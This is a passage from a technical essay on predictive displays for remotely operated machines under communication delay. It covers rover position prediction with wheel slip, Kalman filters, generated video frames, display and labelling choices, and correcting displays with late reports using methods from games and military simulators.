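error = (commanded speed − actual speed) × age of the last position

With 20 percent slip, the difference in speed is 0.02 metres per second. The error in the rover's displayed current position is zero when it enters the soft ground and reaches 1.2 metres a minute later. From then on, the error rises to 1.4 metres between reports, and each new report brings it back to 1.2. If the reports stop, the error keeps growing and reaches 12 metres ten minutes after the last position was recorded.

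This is still much better than holding the last position, which would be 4.8 to 5.6 metres off when reports arrive normally. The prediction is more accurate as long as the rover moves at more than half its commanded speed. If the rover is stuck, the held position is exactly right and the prediction is 6 to 7 metres off.

The overseer does not know the slip, but a builder can assume a range for it, for instance from earlier drives over similar ground. The range gives two limits:

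- nearest position = last position + commanded speed × (1 − largest slip) × age
- farthest position = last position + commanded speed × (1 − smallest slip) × age

The next table gives these limits just after a new position arrives. The rover is actually 4.8 metres beyond that position and will be 9.6 metres beyond it when an order sent now arrives.

| Assumed slip | Range now | Range at command arrival | Is the rover inside? |
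|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5.4–6.0 m | 10.8–12.0 m | No |
| 0–30% | 4.2–6.0 m | 8.4–12.0 m | Yes |
| 0–100% | 0–6.0 m | 0–12.0 m | Yes |

Any measurement error in the recorded position widens the range at both ends.

The bound holds only if the rover slips no more than the builder assumed. If the builder assumes at most 10 percent, the rover is 0.6 metres outside the range now and will be 1.2 metres outside it when the command arrives. The range widens with age, but the rover falls further below its lower limit at the same rate, so waiting never brings it back inside. This range is also the narrowest of the three, so an overseer may think it the most precise.

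Allowing for any wheel slip from 0 to 100 percent is much safer than assuming less variation. The predicted range of positions is then wrong only if the rover moves backwards or slides downhill faster than its commanded speed. That range is too wide for aiming a turn, but it can still show whether the rover could have reached a cliff.

Cars have the same problem on ice or in a crosswind. Prakash and colleagues consider their steering model a decent approximation on normal roads when sideways acceleration is below 4 metres per second squared. Software can re-estimate the car's behaviour from recent data, but a gust may push the car off course before the estimate catches up.

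A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, gives a typical error instead of fixed limits. It alternates between predicting the state and correcting the prediction with an observation. Between reports only the prediction step runs:

- predicted mean = F × last mean + B × command
- predicted variance = F × last variance × Fᵀ + Q

The mean is the best estimate of the state, here position and speed. The variance describes the uncertainty, and its square root is the typical error. F describes how the state develops by itself, B describes the effect of a command, and Fᵀ is the matrix F with its rows and columns swapped. Q is the uncertainty that arises during the step, for example from uneven ground. For a rover on a straight line, with independent errors in its last position and speed, the second formula gives:

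variance of position = variance of last position + age² × variance of speed + age × *q*

where *q* is the variance that new random disturbances add each second.

The builder has to decide which errors belong in the speed term and which in *q*, and this choice can matter more than any of the numbers. Suppose she expects the speed to typically be off by 0.02 metres per second. If she treats this as a new random error every second, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical position error is only 15 centimetres after 60 seconds and 22 after 120. If the speed error persists, as it does in soft ground, the typical position error is 1.2 metres after 60 seconds and 2.4 after 120. By the first calculation, the rover's actual position would be almost eight standard deviations from the prediction, which is practically impossible.

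The variance, like the mean, is therefore a calculated value. Until a new observation arrives, the filter gives the same variance whether the rover is driving normally or is stuck.

Making the machine stay closer to the prediction also reduces the error. In simulations, Prakash and colleagues sent the car target positions about a second ahead instead of steering angles. The car could measure its own state without network delay and correct for wind and slippery ground, and it followed the route better than with the Smith predictor. Similarly, if a rover measured its own slip and sped up to maintain 0.10 metres per second, the overseer's simple prediction would be correct unless the rover got stuck.

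### Video models that generate the missing frames

A predicted position is enough to move a marker on a map, but a remote driver also needs to see the road. In their road tests, Prakash and colleagues used the distance to each object in the last real frame to move every pixel to where it would appear from the car's predicted position. This took about 15 milliseconds per frame. The method cannot show anything that was outside the last frame, so when the car turns, the software fills the empty strip at one side with colours from neighbouring pixels. The image also shows other road users where they were when the camera recorded them.

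Generative video models have learned from large amounts of video how scenes tend to change, and can produce entirely new frames. Khalil and Kwon tested five publicly released models on recordings from CARLA, a driving simulator. The test was "zero-shot", meaning that they did not train the models further for this task. Each model had to generate the next eight frames, which at 15 frames per second cover 0.53 seconds. Three models received the nine preceding frames and two received only the last one. These are the results at the higher of two resolutions, 512 × 320 pixels:

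| Model | Average pixel error (scale 0–255) | Time to generate eight frames |
|---|---|---|
| LTX 2B | 11.6 | 25.4 s |
| LTX 13B | 19.6 | 30.8 s |
| Wan I2V 1.3B | 23.5 | 23.4 s |
| Wan VACE 1.3B | 32.1 | 30.6 s |
| SVD 1.1 | 83.2 | 12.3 s |

All five models were far too slow. The most accurate took 25 seconds to generate about half a second of video, so its prediction of the present would have been out of date long before it appeared. The smaller LTX model beat the larger one, so larger models were not necessarily better.

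It is harder to say whether the best model was accurate enough, because Khalil and Kwon acknowledge that they did not compare the models with simply holding the last frame. In slow town driving, most of the picture may change very little in half a second, so holding the last frame might have scored well.

An average over all pixels also barely reflects errors in small but important objects. If a model leaves out a pedestrian who covers 1,000 of the 163,840 pixels, and each of those pixels is wrong by 100, the average error rises by only 0.6. A falling error doesn't always mean the predictions are better, either. At the lower resolution, SVD's error fell as it predicted further ahead, and Khalil and Kwon think this happened because its frames drifted towards a blurred, generic scene.

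The models also received no driving commands, so they could not take into account that the driver had just braked. Khalil and Kwon ran the models as released, on a single graphics card and at resolutions unlike those they were trained on. They expect that further training or faster software would help, and they do not conclude that generated video is unsuitable for remote driving.

Generated video can also show objects that do not exist, an error that no range of slip can bound. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a video world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, to estimate where its own frames are unreliable. The model takes a starting picture and a robot arm's planned movements and generates a video of the result. A second network estimates, for each small patch of the video, the probability that the patch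 is accurate to within a chosen tolerance.

During training, the second network receives a penalty for each patch. In one version this is the Brier score:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the patch was accurate and 0 if it was not. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If 80 percent of similar patches are accurate, predicting 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.16, while predicting 1 gives 0.20. Training therefore pushes the network towards calibration, meaning that about 80 percent of the patches it assigns 0.8 are accurate.

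In one generated video, as the arm reached for a pot, a green object that did not exist appeared in its gripper, then changed shape and colour. In another, the arm picked up a carrot that had suddenly appeared. The system coloured both objects red to mark high uncertainty. It also marked areas hidden behind the arm. On DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, the stated probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average and 17 at worst.

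A well-calibrated system can still fail to pick out the inaccurate patches. If 80 percent of all patches are accurate, a network that gives every patch a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the carrot. The system does better than that, but its confidence was fairly weakly correlated with the actual error. The correlation was −0.37 for the best version and −0.17 for a more flexible one, where −1 would be a perfect match. Mei and colleagues chose the green object and the carrot to illustrate the method, and they do not report how many invented objects it missed.

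The theoretical guarantee of calibration applies only to scenes like those in the training data. Mei and colleagues also tested 50 runs with unfamiliar objects, lighting and backgrounds, and calibration was only slightly worse. These runs used a robot arm in a toy kitchen, so they don't establish how well the method would work on a road or on Mars. Because the model works from a short stretch of past video, it can lose track of regions it had earlier marked as uncertain, which is a particular drawback when the delay is long.

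## Choosing what the display shows

Once designers can calculate a delayed machine's probable position, they have to decide how to draw it. *The phantom robot* (1990) describes a much-cited display that Bejczy, Kim and Venema built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. The operator controlled a PUMA, an industrial robot arm, and watched it through a camera. A computer drew a detailed image of the arm, called the phantom, over the delayed camera picture. Like the stick figure that Sheridan describes, the phantom moved at once, and the real arm followed after the delay.

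The JPL team tried this with a very simple tapping task. When the delay was long, the phantom significantly improved performance while the arm was moving through empty space. Contact is probably harder, because the phantom can pass through a bolt that would stop the real arm. Bejczy and colleagues also concluded that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic display. In a single flat picture, the phantom can seem to touch a target when it is well in front of it. Black's students had a similar problem judging depth on a television screen.

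Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1992), in *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay*, say the phantom arm's realistic perspective and lighting improved control. Kim and Bejczy (1993), in *Demonstration of a high-fidelity predictive/preview display technique for telerobotic servicing in space*, later used the method with a delay of several seconds and drew the objects as well as the arm. They used careful calibration to line the drawings up with the camera picture, because otherwise the operator would see a gap between the phantom and the real arm even when the prediction was perfect.

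An overlay also keeps the observed arm on the screen, so when the real arm catches up, the operator can see whether it stopped where the phantom did. She could not make that comparison if the display showed only the prediction.

### Six ways to show the same rover

The phantom is one of several options, which would show the rover in soft ground quite differently. At 70 seconds, the rover's overseer receives the position recorded at 10 seconds and immediately orders a stop. The rover is actually at 5.6 metres.

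| Display | What the overseer would see |
|---|---|
| Observed state only, with its age | The rover at 0.8 m, 60 seconds ago |
| Predicted state only | The rover at 6.8 m |
| Predicted figure over the delayed image | An outline at 6.8 m, on a picture taken from 0.8 m |
| Path | A line from 0.8 m to 12.8 m, where the rover should stop |
| Range of possible positions | A band from 5.0 to 6.8 m, assuming slip of 0 to 30 percent |
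| Commands in transit | A stop order due to arrive at 130 seconds, with the first news of it due at 190 |

The observed state is reliable but a minute old, so the overseer has to work out the present position herself. Showing the observed state is fine for a machine that has stopped, and may be the best choice for one so unpredictable that any calculated position would be a guess.

A display that shows a predicted state spares the operator from calculating it herself, but if it shows nothing else, she cannot check the prediction against an observation. Drawing the prediction over the delayed image shows her both but makes the screen busier. Adding a path shows where the orders she has already given should take the rover.

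Only the range allows for wheel slip. The list of commands in transit gives no position, but it reminds her that the rover is still driving and that a second stop order would not stop it sooner.

### A predicted view or a predicted figure

In *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks*, Matheson, Donmez and colleagues compared two of these options on a real rover. Twelve students drove it through an obstacle course they could see only through its camera, with the video delayed by three seconds.

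In the "projected" display, software cropped and stretched the delayed picture to imitate the view from the rover's calculated position. This worked well on straight stretches but distorted the picture in turns. The "avatar" display showed the delayed picture unaltered, with a green outline of the rover at its calculated position and white outlines at its positions over the previous three seconds. The white outlines were evenly spaced in time, so the driver could judge the rover's speed from the distance between them.

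The students were significantly faster with either display than with delayed video alone. Each display closed at least half of the gap in median time between driving with and without the delay. The students reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the avatar than with the projected view. Neither display helped them steer more centrally between pairs of obstacles. They did that better only without the delay, but they always drove without it last, so practice may account for some of the difference.

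Both predictions assumed that the rover obeyed its commands on flat ground. Matheson and colleagues think the displays would probably be worth using on the Moon anyway, because each new picture replaces the old prediction before its error has grown for more than three seconds. This argument is fair for a three-second delay but much weaker for the rover in soft ground, where a minute's delay makes the prediction 1.2 metres wrong.

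A predicted view can also stop people from noticing the delay. Matsuo, Perusquía-Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Vehicle Telepresence Maneuvering with Live Video and 3D Point Cloud*, tested this with 15 volunteers and a delay of about 2.5 seconds. Their software turned stereo camera images into a cloud of coloured points and redrew the scene from the vehicle's current position. A hybrid version showed the redrawn scene while the vehicle was moving and switched to ordinary video once the video had caught up. The researchers did not tell the volunteers about the prediction.

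The volunteers drove the course faster with the hybrid than with delayed video. The hybrid saved no significant time when they had to position the vehicle to read sums off three monitors. With either predicted view, they noticed the delay much less and felt more as if they were driving a vehicle on site. One said of the point cloud, "The robot's position was easy to grasp without any delay."

This is a success for a driver but worrying for an overseer, because the camera's information was as old as before and she would no longer feel that it was. The vehicle's displayed position was fairly current, however, because the researchers sent the vehicle's own wheel measurements to the display without the extra two seconds of delay, rather than predicting the position. A real long-distance link would delay those measurements too.

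The point cloud was also blurry and had holes when the vehicle turned. One man said he strongly felt he was driving by remote control when the picture was extremely poor. Improving the picture, as a designer would naturally want to do, would remove one of the few signs that a computer had generated it.

### A path, an envelope and a queue of commands

In their 2026 study, Cardinaels and colleagues compared four displays at a round trip of 2.56 seconds. Twenty-four people with no experience of telerobotics drove a simulated robot over lunar terrain to a target as fast as they could. Each of them used all four displays, in a balanced order:

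- *Baseline* was the delayed video alone.
- *Network* added a timeline for each arrow key. Every key press appeared as a green block that took 2.56 seconds to cross the timeline.
- *Path* added three lines on the ground, one for each wheel and one for the middle, showing where the driver's commands should take the robot.
- *Envelope* surrounded the predicted path with a translucent cone, whose edges marked the largest deviation that slipping wheels and other disturbances could cause.

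The researchers stopped any run after 300 seconds. They counted every gap of at least 2.56 seconds between key presses as a pause, a sign that the driver was moving and then waiting.

| Display | Mean time | Median number of pauses | Reported mental demand (0–20) | Runs that hit the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 198.5 s | 5.0 | 13.2 | 2 of 24 |
| Network | 204.2 s | 8.5 | 12.1 | 4 of 24 |
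| Path | 138.3 s | 1.0 | 7.3 | 0 of 24 |
| Envelope | 184.8 s | 1.0 | 9.3 | 2 of 24 |

The median run took 135.2 seconds with Path and 209.9 seconds with delayed video. Path was significantly faster than each of the other displays, and 19 of the 24 participants ranked it first for control. It also reduced the number of pauses. Each additional pause was associated with about four more seconds on the run, which is consistent with Black's finding that a wait adds slightly more time than the delay itself.

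Network had no measurable benefit. Its users knew when a command would take effect, but they still had to work out where the robot would be by then. One user said the timelines helped with understanding what would happen but not with controlling the robot.

Envelope is the most relevant display here because it was the only one that showed uncertainty. It significantly lowered mental demand compared with delayed video, but the time it saved was too small and variable to be statistically reliable. One participant used the cone to see whether the robot might hit a rock. Another mostly watched the middle of the cone's edge, treating the range as a single predicted position.

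Cardinaels and colleagues conclude that the path should be the main guide because an operator needs a definite future position to act on. This is convincing for steering, but an overseer often needs to know something else, such as whether the rover has already passed a rock at 6 metres. The predicted position of 6.8 metres suggests that it has. The band from 5.0 to 6.8 metres shows that it may not have, and at 5.6 metres it has not. An overseer can use the band when deciding whether to approve something, even though a driver can't aim at it.

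The speed test was also rather unfair to Envelope, which is mainly meant to show where the robot could end up if things go wrong. Cliffs and boundaries kept the robot near its route, so a driver who relied on a wrong prediction might lose time but couldn't go far off course. The researchers did not measure accuracy separately.

Path's success is therefore weak evidence about whether its users held false beliefs. The lines were calculated for perfect grip, but the simulator disturbed the robot with wheel slip, uneven motors and sloping ground, so the prediction must often have been slightly wrong. Participants rated their understanding far higher with Path than with delayed video, but the researchers did not measure trust or ask participants where they thought the robot was and compare the answers with its actual position. Experiments that deliberately show people wrong predictions are a better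 test of whether users form false beliefs.

Envelope had an advantage in the simulator because its limits came from the same disturbance model that moved the robot, which guaranteed that the robot would stay inside the cone. On real ground, someone has to estimate the limits, as with the rover's slip, and may get them wrong.

Cardinaels and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which the display keeps a single path but shortens it or fades its less reliable parts when confidence falls. This might suit drivers better than a cone, but an overseer could easily take a short path to mean that the rover will stop soon. A note such as "prediction ends here" on a shortened path would help prevent that misreading.

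### When the delay is short

Prediction seems to make much less difference when the delay is only a fraction of a second. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025), researchers at Ariel University in Israel had 29 students drive a simulated car through a town with pedestrians, traffic lights, oncoming cars and vehicles that stopped in front of them. The students drove with a delay of 50 milliseconds, with 150 milliseconds, and with 150 milliseconds plus a black shape that extended the car to its predicted position.

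The prediction did not significantly improve completion times, navigation errors, crashes or workload. There were three crashes at 150 milliseconds with the display, three without it, and none at 50 milliseconds, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. The longer delay had not reliably harmed performance, so the display had little to correct. At 10 metres per second, a typical town speed, the predicted car was only 1.5 metres ahead.

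Drivers braked harder with the display in some situations. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, their strongest braking was 2.2 times as hard as at a delay of 50 milliseconds. The black shape vanished when the car stopped, because delay times speed was then zero, and reappeared when the car moved off. The Ariel researchers suspect that its return made drivers think they were further forward than they intended. They may be right, but they analysed many manoeuvres separately, and in one other manoeuvre drivers braked more gently with the display.

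The students still rated the display moderately well, giving its information, usefulness and interface 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5, so a designer who relied on user ratings alone would have kept it.

Experiments with longer delays have had better results. The following figures come from the Ariel researchers' review of earlier work:

- Brudnak (2016) found that a 500-millisecond delay reduced driving speed by 30 percent without prediction and by 9 percent with it. The average deviation from the path rose by 148 percent without prediction and 60 percent with it. He had only five simulation runs for each condition.
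- Davis, Smyth and McDowell (2010) tested ten people at 700 milliseconds. With prediction they drove faster and stayed closer to the middle of the lane, whether the delay was constant or variable.
- Dybvik and colleagues (2021) had 57 people manoeuvre a real vehicle into a marked target zone at 700 milliseconds. Prediction improved their performance by 20 percent, but it did not significantly reduce their workload.

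The experiments differ in traffic as well as delay, so they don't establish that prediction starts to help somewhere between 150 and 500 milliseconds. All three at the longer delays used courses without other road users, whereas the Ariel students drove in traffic. A predicted position helps a driver stay in the lane, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a pedestrian is about to cross. In the road tests by Prakash and colleagues, prediction helped a driver follow a bend at about the same short delay as in the Ariel study. The test was tiny, but it suggests that the task may matter as well as the delay. Separating the two effects would require testing both tasks at both short and long delays.

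### A predicted car among past pedestrians

A display that predicts only the vehicle's position has a further problem in traffic. It produces a mixed-time image, which shows the vehicle where it should be now but everyone around it where the camera last recorded them.

Suppose a remotely driven car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the picture is half a second old. In the picture, a pedestrian walking towards the car's path at 1.5 metres per second is still 0.6 metres away from it. The display draws the car at its predicted position, five metres ahead of where the camera took the picture, but leaves the pedestrian where the picture shows her, so the car seems set to pass her safely. But she has walked another 0.75 metres since then and is now 0.15 metres inside the car's path.

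In an ordinary delayed picture, everything is equally old, so every gap between two objects was real when the camera recorded it. The mixed-time image shows a gap that never existed, because when the pedestrian was 0.6 metres from the car's path, the car was still five metres further back.

JPL's phantom did not have this difficulty, because the operator used it against what Bejczy and colleagues call a "static task image". Cardinaels and colleagues also used static terrain, but they warn that in real use other vehicles may move during the delay. The mixture is harder to spot in a predicted view than with an outline, because the whole picture looks current. Neither can show anything that appeared after the camera took the last picture, such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

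Most of the simulator evidence isn't relevant to this problem. The Ariel and Cardinaels simulators delayed the driver's commands but not the picture. Drivers waited as long to see the result as they would have with delayed video, so the vehicle felt the same to drive. But the picture was current, and pedestrians were where they appeared on the screen, so these experiments can't show whether people mistake an old picture for a current one. The experiments by Matheson and colleagues and Matsuo and colleagues did delay the video, but they had no pedestrians.

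One solution is to predict the pedestrians' positions as well. Extrapolation would correctly put the woman in the example in the car's path. But she could stop or turn back, and the display has no list of commands from which to calculate her movements. Shading everywhere she could have reached would be safer. If a pedestrian can run at 3 metres per second, the shaded circle has a radius of 1.5 metres after half a second and 9 metres after three seconds.

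A circle 18 metres across would cover most streets. With a delay that long, the display cannot help an overseer guide a car past pedestrians, so the car has to avoid them by itself. The overseer would probably be better off with an unaltered delayed picture, labelled with its time, and a separate map showing only the car's predicted position and things like walls and kerbs. This is a design judgement, since none of the experiments described here compares such a map with a mixed-time image.

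Status panels can also mix data from different times. A rover's panel might combine a position calculated for the present, a battery reading from a minute ago and a map of rocks from last week. The map is still accurate because the rocks have not moved, but the battery reading could be misleading if the rover has been using extra power to drive through soft ground since then.

### Labelling rules

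Clear labels could prevent some of these misunderstandings, but none of the experiments above compared different labels. The rules in this table are based mainly on reasoning and on accidents such as MH370, in which a user did not notice that the position was projected.

| Rule | Example for the rover at 70 seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source: name the kind of state beside every item | "Recorded" at 0.8 m, "predicted" at 6.8 m, "ordered" beside the stop | Design judgement |
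| Time: give the moment to which the item refers | "Predicted for now" or "predicted for when your order arrives" | Design judgement |
| Age: count from the moment of recording | "Recorded 60 s ago", rising every second | Design judgement |
| Range: show it together with its main assumption | "5.0–6.8 m if slip is 30% or less" | Partly tested: a worst-case cone reduced mental demand but not time, and nobody tested the wording or what users believed |
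| Stopped reports: change the display when a report is overdue | "Position report missing", followed by the time of the last one | Design judgement |

The display should give the source in words, because users may not know what a colour or symbol means. The untrained controllers in Dakar may not have known. The label should also stay with the number when someone copies it or reads it out. If the airline's tracker had labelled MH370's coordinates "predicted, not observed" in this way, the warning might have reached Ho Chi Minh City too.

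Honest labelling also includes rounding. When the range is 1.8 metres wide, showing the rover's position as 6.80 metres implies far more precision than the estimate has, and whole metres would be enough.

Whether to mark a most likely position inside the range depends on the overseer's task. If she has to choose where the rover should turn, she needs the mark, and without it she may pick the middle of the range. If she only needs to know what the rover could hit, the designer should leave out the mark because it will draw her attention away from the edges.

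The rule for stopped reports needs a specific time limit. The rover's newest position should never be more than 70 seconds old, so the display could announce a missing report when the position is 75 seconds old, which allows five seconds for small variations.

The display should not remove the predicted rover without explanation. In the Ariel study, the predicted car disappeared every time the real one stopped, so its absence could not have served as a warning of lost data. A designer should give a disappearance only one meaning and explain it in words on the screen.

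After a report goes missing, the predicted figure can stay for as long as it is accurate enough to be useful. With slip of 0 to 30 percent, the range widens by three centimetres a second, so it is three metres wide when the last position is 100 seconds old. If the overseer needs a range no wider than that to make decisions, the figure should disappear at 100 seconds and leave only the range.

By then the range needs a more cautious assumption. The builder chose 30 percent as the maximum slip for normal driving, but a rover that has stopped reporting may be stuck. The display should therefore extend the range back to the last recorded position. If that position was 0.8 metres, the range after 100 seconds runs from 0.8 to 10.8 metres.

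## Correcting the display when observations arrive

Each report from the rover describes a moment that the display has already drawn. The software has to check whether the report contradicts the drawing and, if so, correct the drawn position. Engineers who build online games, military simulators and tracking systems face the same problem and use similar methods.

### Comparing a position with the right prediction

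Suppose that the ground is firm and the rover drives exactly as ordered. At 70 seconds, a report arrives giving the rover's position at 10 seconds as 1.0 metre. The display shows the rover at 7.0 metres. Software that subtracts one figure from the other calculates an error of 6 metres, but both figures are correct, because the rover drove 6 metres in the minute that the report took to arrive.

If the software responds by moving the drawn rover back to 1.0 metre, it creates a real error of 6 metres. If it sounds an alarm instead, the alarm will go off at every report, and the overseer will learn to ignore it. The false error also makes real ones harder to notice. On the soft ground, the same subtraction gives 6.2 metres, barely more than the 6.0 it gives when nothing is wrong.

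The software should therefore store its predictions and compare each position with the prediction for the moment of recording. On the soft ground at 70 seconds, the procedure is:

1. Find the stored prediction for 10 seconds, which is 1.0 metre. The observed position is 0.8 metres, so the residual is −0.2 metres.
2. Replace the stored state for 10 seconds with the observed one.
3. Replay the commands that were in force from 10 to 70 seconds. The rover had orders to drive at 0.10 metres per second, which adds 6.0 metres.
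4. Redraw the rover at 6.8 metres.
5. Record the residual and how far the drawn rover moved.

The store must hold predictions from further back than the longest delay, or there will be no prediction to compare with the oldest reports. An observation may also have been recorded at a time between two stored predictions. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) handles a similar gap by interpolating between two motion measurements to create a state for the exact moment.

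It is worth storing both the latest prediction for each moment and the one the screen showed at the time. Every replay revises the predictions for the recent past, and the procedure above uses the latest revision, but an auditor also needs to know what the overseer saw. In the example, the screen showed 6.8 metres at 70 seconds. The position recorded at 70 seconds was 5.6 metres, but it didn't arrive until 130 seconds. Only a comparison of these two values shows that the display was off by 1.2 metres.

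### Replaying commands

In many online games, a central server decides where each player's character is. The player's computer predicts the result of each key press and shows it without waiting for the server. Game programmers call this client-side prediction. Gambetta's *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part II)* gives an example of how it can go wrong.

A character stands at position 10, and the player presses the right arrow twice. The display quickly moves the character to 12, the predicted position. After 250 milliseconds, the server's first reply gives the position as 11. A simple program moves the character back to 11, then forward to 12 when the next reply arrives. The first reply was correct, but the server had sent it before processing the second key press.

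Server reconciliation solves this by numbering the commands. Each reply includes the number of the last command the server has processed. The player's computer deletes its copies of the commands up to that number, starts from the position in the reply and replays the remaining commands. In the example, it starts from 11, replays the second key press and gets 12, so the character stays where it is.

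*Server In-game Protocol Design and Optimization* (Bernier, 2001) describes the same method in the shooting game *Half-Life*. With 50 frames a second and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the player's computer has five commands to replay at any time. It runs the same movement code as the server, so that differences in code don't cause the two to disagree. The method remains standard in game software, and *Client Prediction & Reconciliation* documents a version for programmers who use the Colyseus framework.

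Numbered commands would help the rover's overseer too. Suppose she orders a stop at 70 seconds, which should take effect at 130. At 140 seconds, a report arrives that places the rover at 6.4 metres at 80 seconds. From that position, the display replays 50 seconds of driving and then the stop, and it shows the rover stopped at 11.4 metres. The rover actually stopped at 10.4 metres. Each further report moves the displayed position back by 0.2 metres, until it matches the actual position at 190 seconds.

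If the stop order had been lost, the display would show the same stationary rover at 140 seconds. At 200 seconds, a report recorded at 140 would arrive without the order's number, and the software would detect that the rover had not received the order. By then the rover would be at 16 metres.

In games, a player's computer replays every command that the server has not yet acknowledged. A display that uses this method to show the rover's present position must leave out commands that are still in transit.

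Replaying a step can also repeat its side effects. Bernier warns that a game must not play the same footstep sound each time it replays a step, and his program plays each sound only the first time. An overseer's display that recalculates the last minute every ten seconds could announce six times that the rover has crossed a boundary. It should announce the crossing once, and withdraw the announcement if a later replay shows that the rover has not crossed.

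Gambetta advises against predicting results that are hard to reverse. A game can show blood when a player hits an opponent, but it should not show the opponent dying until the server confirms the death, since the opponent may have used a first-aid kit just before the hit. A rover's display should likewise mark a waypoint as reached only after an observation confirms it.

### Noisy and out-of-order measurements

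A game server's position is correct by definition, because the server decides it. A rover's recorded position is a measurement with an error of its own, so replacing the predicted state entirely may not be the best correction. A Kalman filter moves the estimate only part of the way towards the measurement. For a single position, the fraction, called the gain, is:

gain = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

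Suppose the recorded position has a typical error of 5 centimetres and the stored prediction has one of 20. The gain is then 0.94, and the residual of −0.2 metres moves the estimated position at 10 seconds from 1.0 to about 0.81 metres, almost the same as replacing the prediction with the observation. But if the builder wrongly assumes that the prediction is accurate to 2 centimetres, the gain is only 0.14, and the observation corrects the estimate very little, moving it to 0.97 metres.

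Larsen, Andersen and colleagues (1998), in *Incorporation of Time Delayed Measurements in a Discrete-time Kalman Filter*, compare several ways of using a late measurement. The most straightforward is to go back to the moment of the measurement, correct the estimate there and recalculate everything since. A cheaper method applies the old residual directly to the present:

corrected present estimate = present estimate + gain × (late measurement − stored estimate for the same moment)

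The gain here must also depend on how much of an error in the old estimate carries over into the present one. *Localization of Internet-based Mobile Robot* (2017) uses an equation of the same form for a robot that people control over the internet.

Larsen and colleagues simulated a motor with two sensors, a fast but noisy one and an accurate camera whose measurements arrived late. Full recalculation gave the best achievable estimates, and the methods that needed less computation did not always match them. No method fully made up for the delay.

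They considered recalculation practical only when the delay was short or computing time did not matter. Computing time hardly matters now for an overseer's display. Oliver, Ryan and Ross found in *Performance of Dead Reckoning Algorithms Across Technology Eras* that a 2017 laptop ran one standard set of prediction algorithms nearly 2,000 times as fast as the slowest machine in a 1994 test. A display that gets one position every ten seconds has time to recalculate several minutes of driving each time, and an auditor can follow recalculation more easily than the shortcuts.

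Measurements may also arrive out of order when several sensors have different delays. *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking* (Bar-Shalom, 2000) gives an exact update for this case. Earlier methods ignored or only partly accounted for the random disturbances between the late measurement and the present. In *Optimal Update with Out-of-Sequence Measurements*, Zhang, Li and Zhu work out the least information about the past that a system must store to make such an update.

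A display that always predicts from the report that arrived last can become less accurate when reports arrive out of order. Suppose that at 95 seconds a second sensor delivers a position measured at 15 seconds. The display already has a position measured at 30 seconds, from which it predicts that the rover is now at 8.9 metres. Predicting from the older position instead would put the rover at 9.2 metres, further from its actual position of 7.6 metres. The software should insert the late position into the history according to when it was measured, and keep predicting from the newer one.

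### Reporting only when the prediction is wrong

Military simulators correct their displays differently because they need to limit network traffic. Many exchange data through the Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) protocol. IEEE (2012) published the protocol's latest version as standard 1278.1 and now lists it as inactive. Each simulator draws the others' tanks and aircraft by dead reckoning, extrapolating from each vehicle's last report.

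*Modelling of Dead Reckoning and Heartbeat Update Mechanisms in Distributed Interactive Simulation*, by Ryan and Oliver, describes a simulator that runs an accurate model of its own aircraft and a copy of the dead reckoning that other simulators use to predict the aircraft's position. It sends a new report when the two positions differ by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 1 metre, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second around a circle of 5 kilometres radius required 314 reports per lap when the prediction used only velocity, and 58 when it also used acceleration.

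A rover that knows its orders and measures its own position could do the same. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, it would notice after 25 seconds on the soft ground that the overseer's prediction was half a metre wrong, and its report would arrive at 85 seconds. By then the error on the screen would be 1.7 metres. Ryan and Oliver say that a threshold on straight-line distance ensures that the drawn entity is never further than that from the real one. This is true only if reports arrive at once. With a delay, the limit is:

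largest error = threshold + growth of the error during the one-way delay

When a rover reports only after its error passes a threshold, an overseer also can't tell whether a silent rover is where the display shows it or has lost power. DIS therefore requires a regular report, called the heartbeat, even when the prediction is accurate. By default, the heartbeat is sent every 5 seconds, and other simulators remove an entity after 12 seconds without a report. An overseer's display needs a heartbeat too, so that the overseer can tell when a report is missing.

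### Jumping and smoothing

A correction makes the drawn rover jump. Bernier counts a visible shift of the player's position as a drawback of prediction, and designers of games and simulators often smooth it out. Heller (1998), in *DIS Java VRML Entity State Protocol Data Unit Smoothing*, uses a formula from the DIS standard:

drawn position = old track + (new track − old track) × time since the report ÷ average time between reports

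The old track is extrapolated from the previous report, and the new track from the latest one. The drawing moves gradually from the old track to the new one. The next table applies the formula to the rover on soft ground.

| Time | Actual position | Drawn with a jump | Drawn with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 s, before the report | 5.6 m | 7.0 m | 7.0 m |
| 70 s, after the report | 5.6 m | 6.8 m | 7.0 m |
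| 75 s | 6.0 m | 7.3 m | 7.4 m |
| 80 s, before the report | 6.4 m | 7.8 m | 7.8 m |
| 80 s, after the report | 6.4 m | 7.6 m | 7.8 m |

The error varies between 1.2 and 1.4 metres with jumps and stays at 1.4 metres with smoothing. Heller acknowledges that smoothing gives up some accuracy when a report arrives, and here the loss is small. The bigger problem is that smoothing hides the model's mistake from the overseer. With jumps, the displayed rover drives at its commanded speed and jumps back 20 centimetres every ten seconds, always in the same direction, which is a clear sign that the real rover is slower than the model assumes. With smoothing, it moves steadily at 0.08 metres per second and appears to be working normally.

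Duncan and Gračanin (2003), in *Pre-Reckoning Algorithm for Distributed Virtual Environments*, give the example of a person in a maze who turns down a side corridor when the model predicted they would walk straight on. A gradual correction could then show the person walking through a wall. Duncan and Gračanin also warn that the error may grow during the correction.

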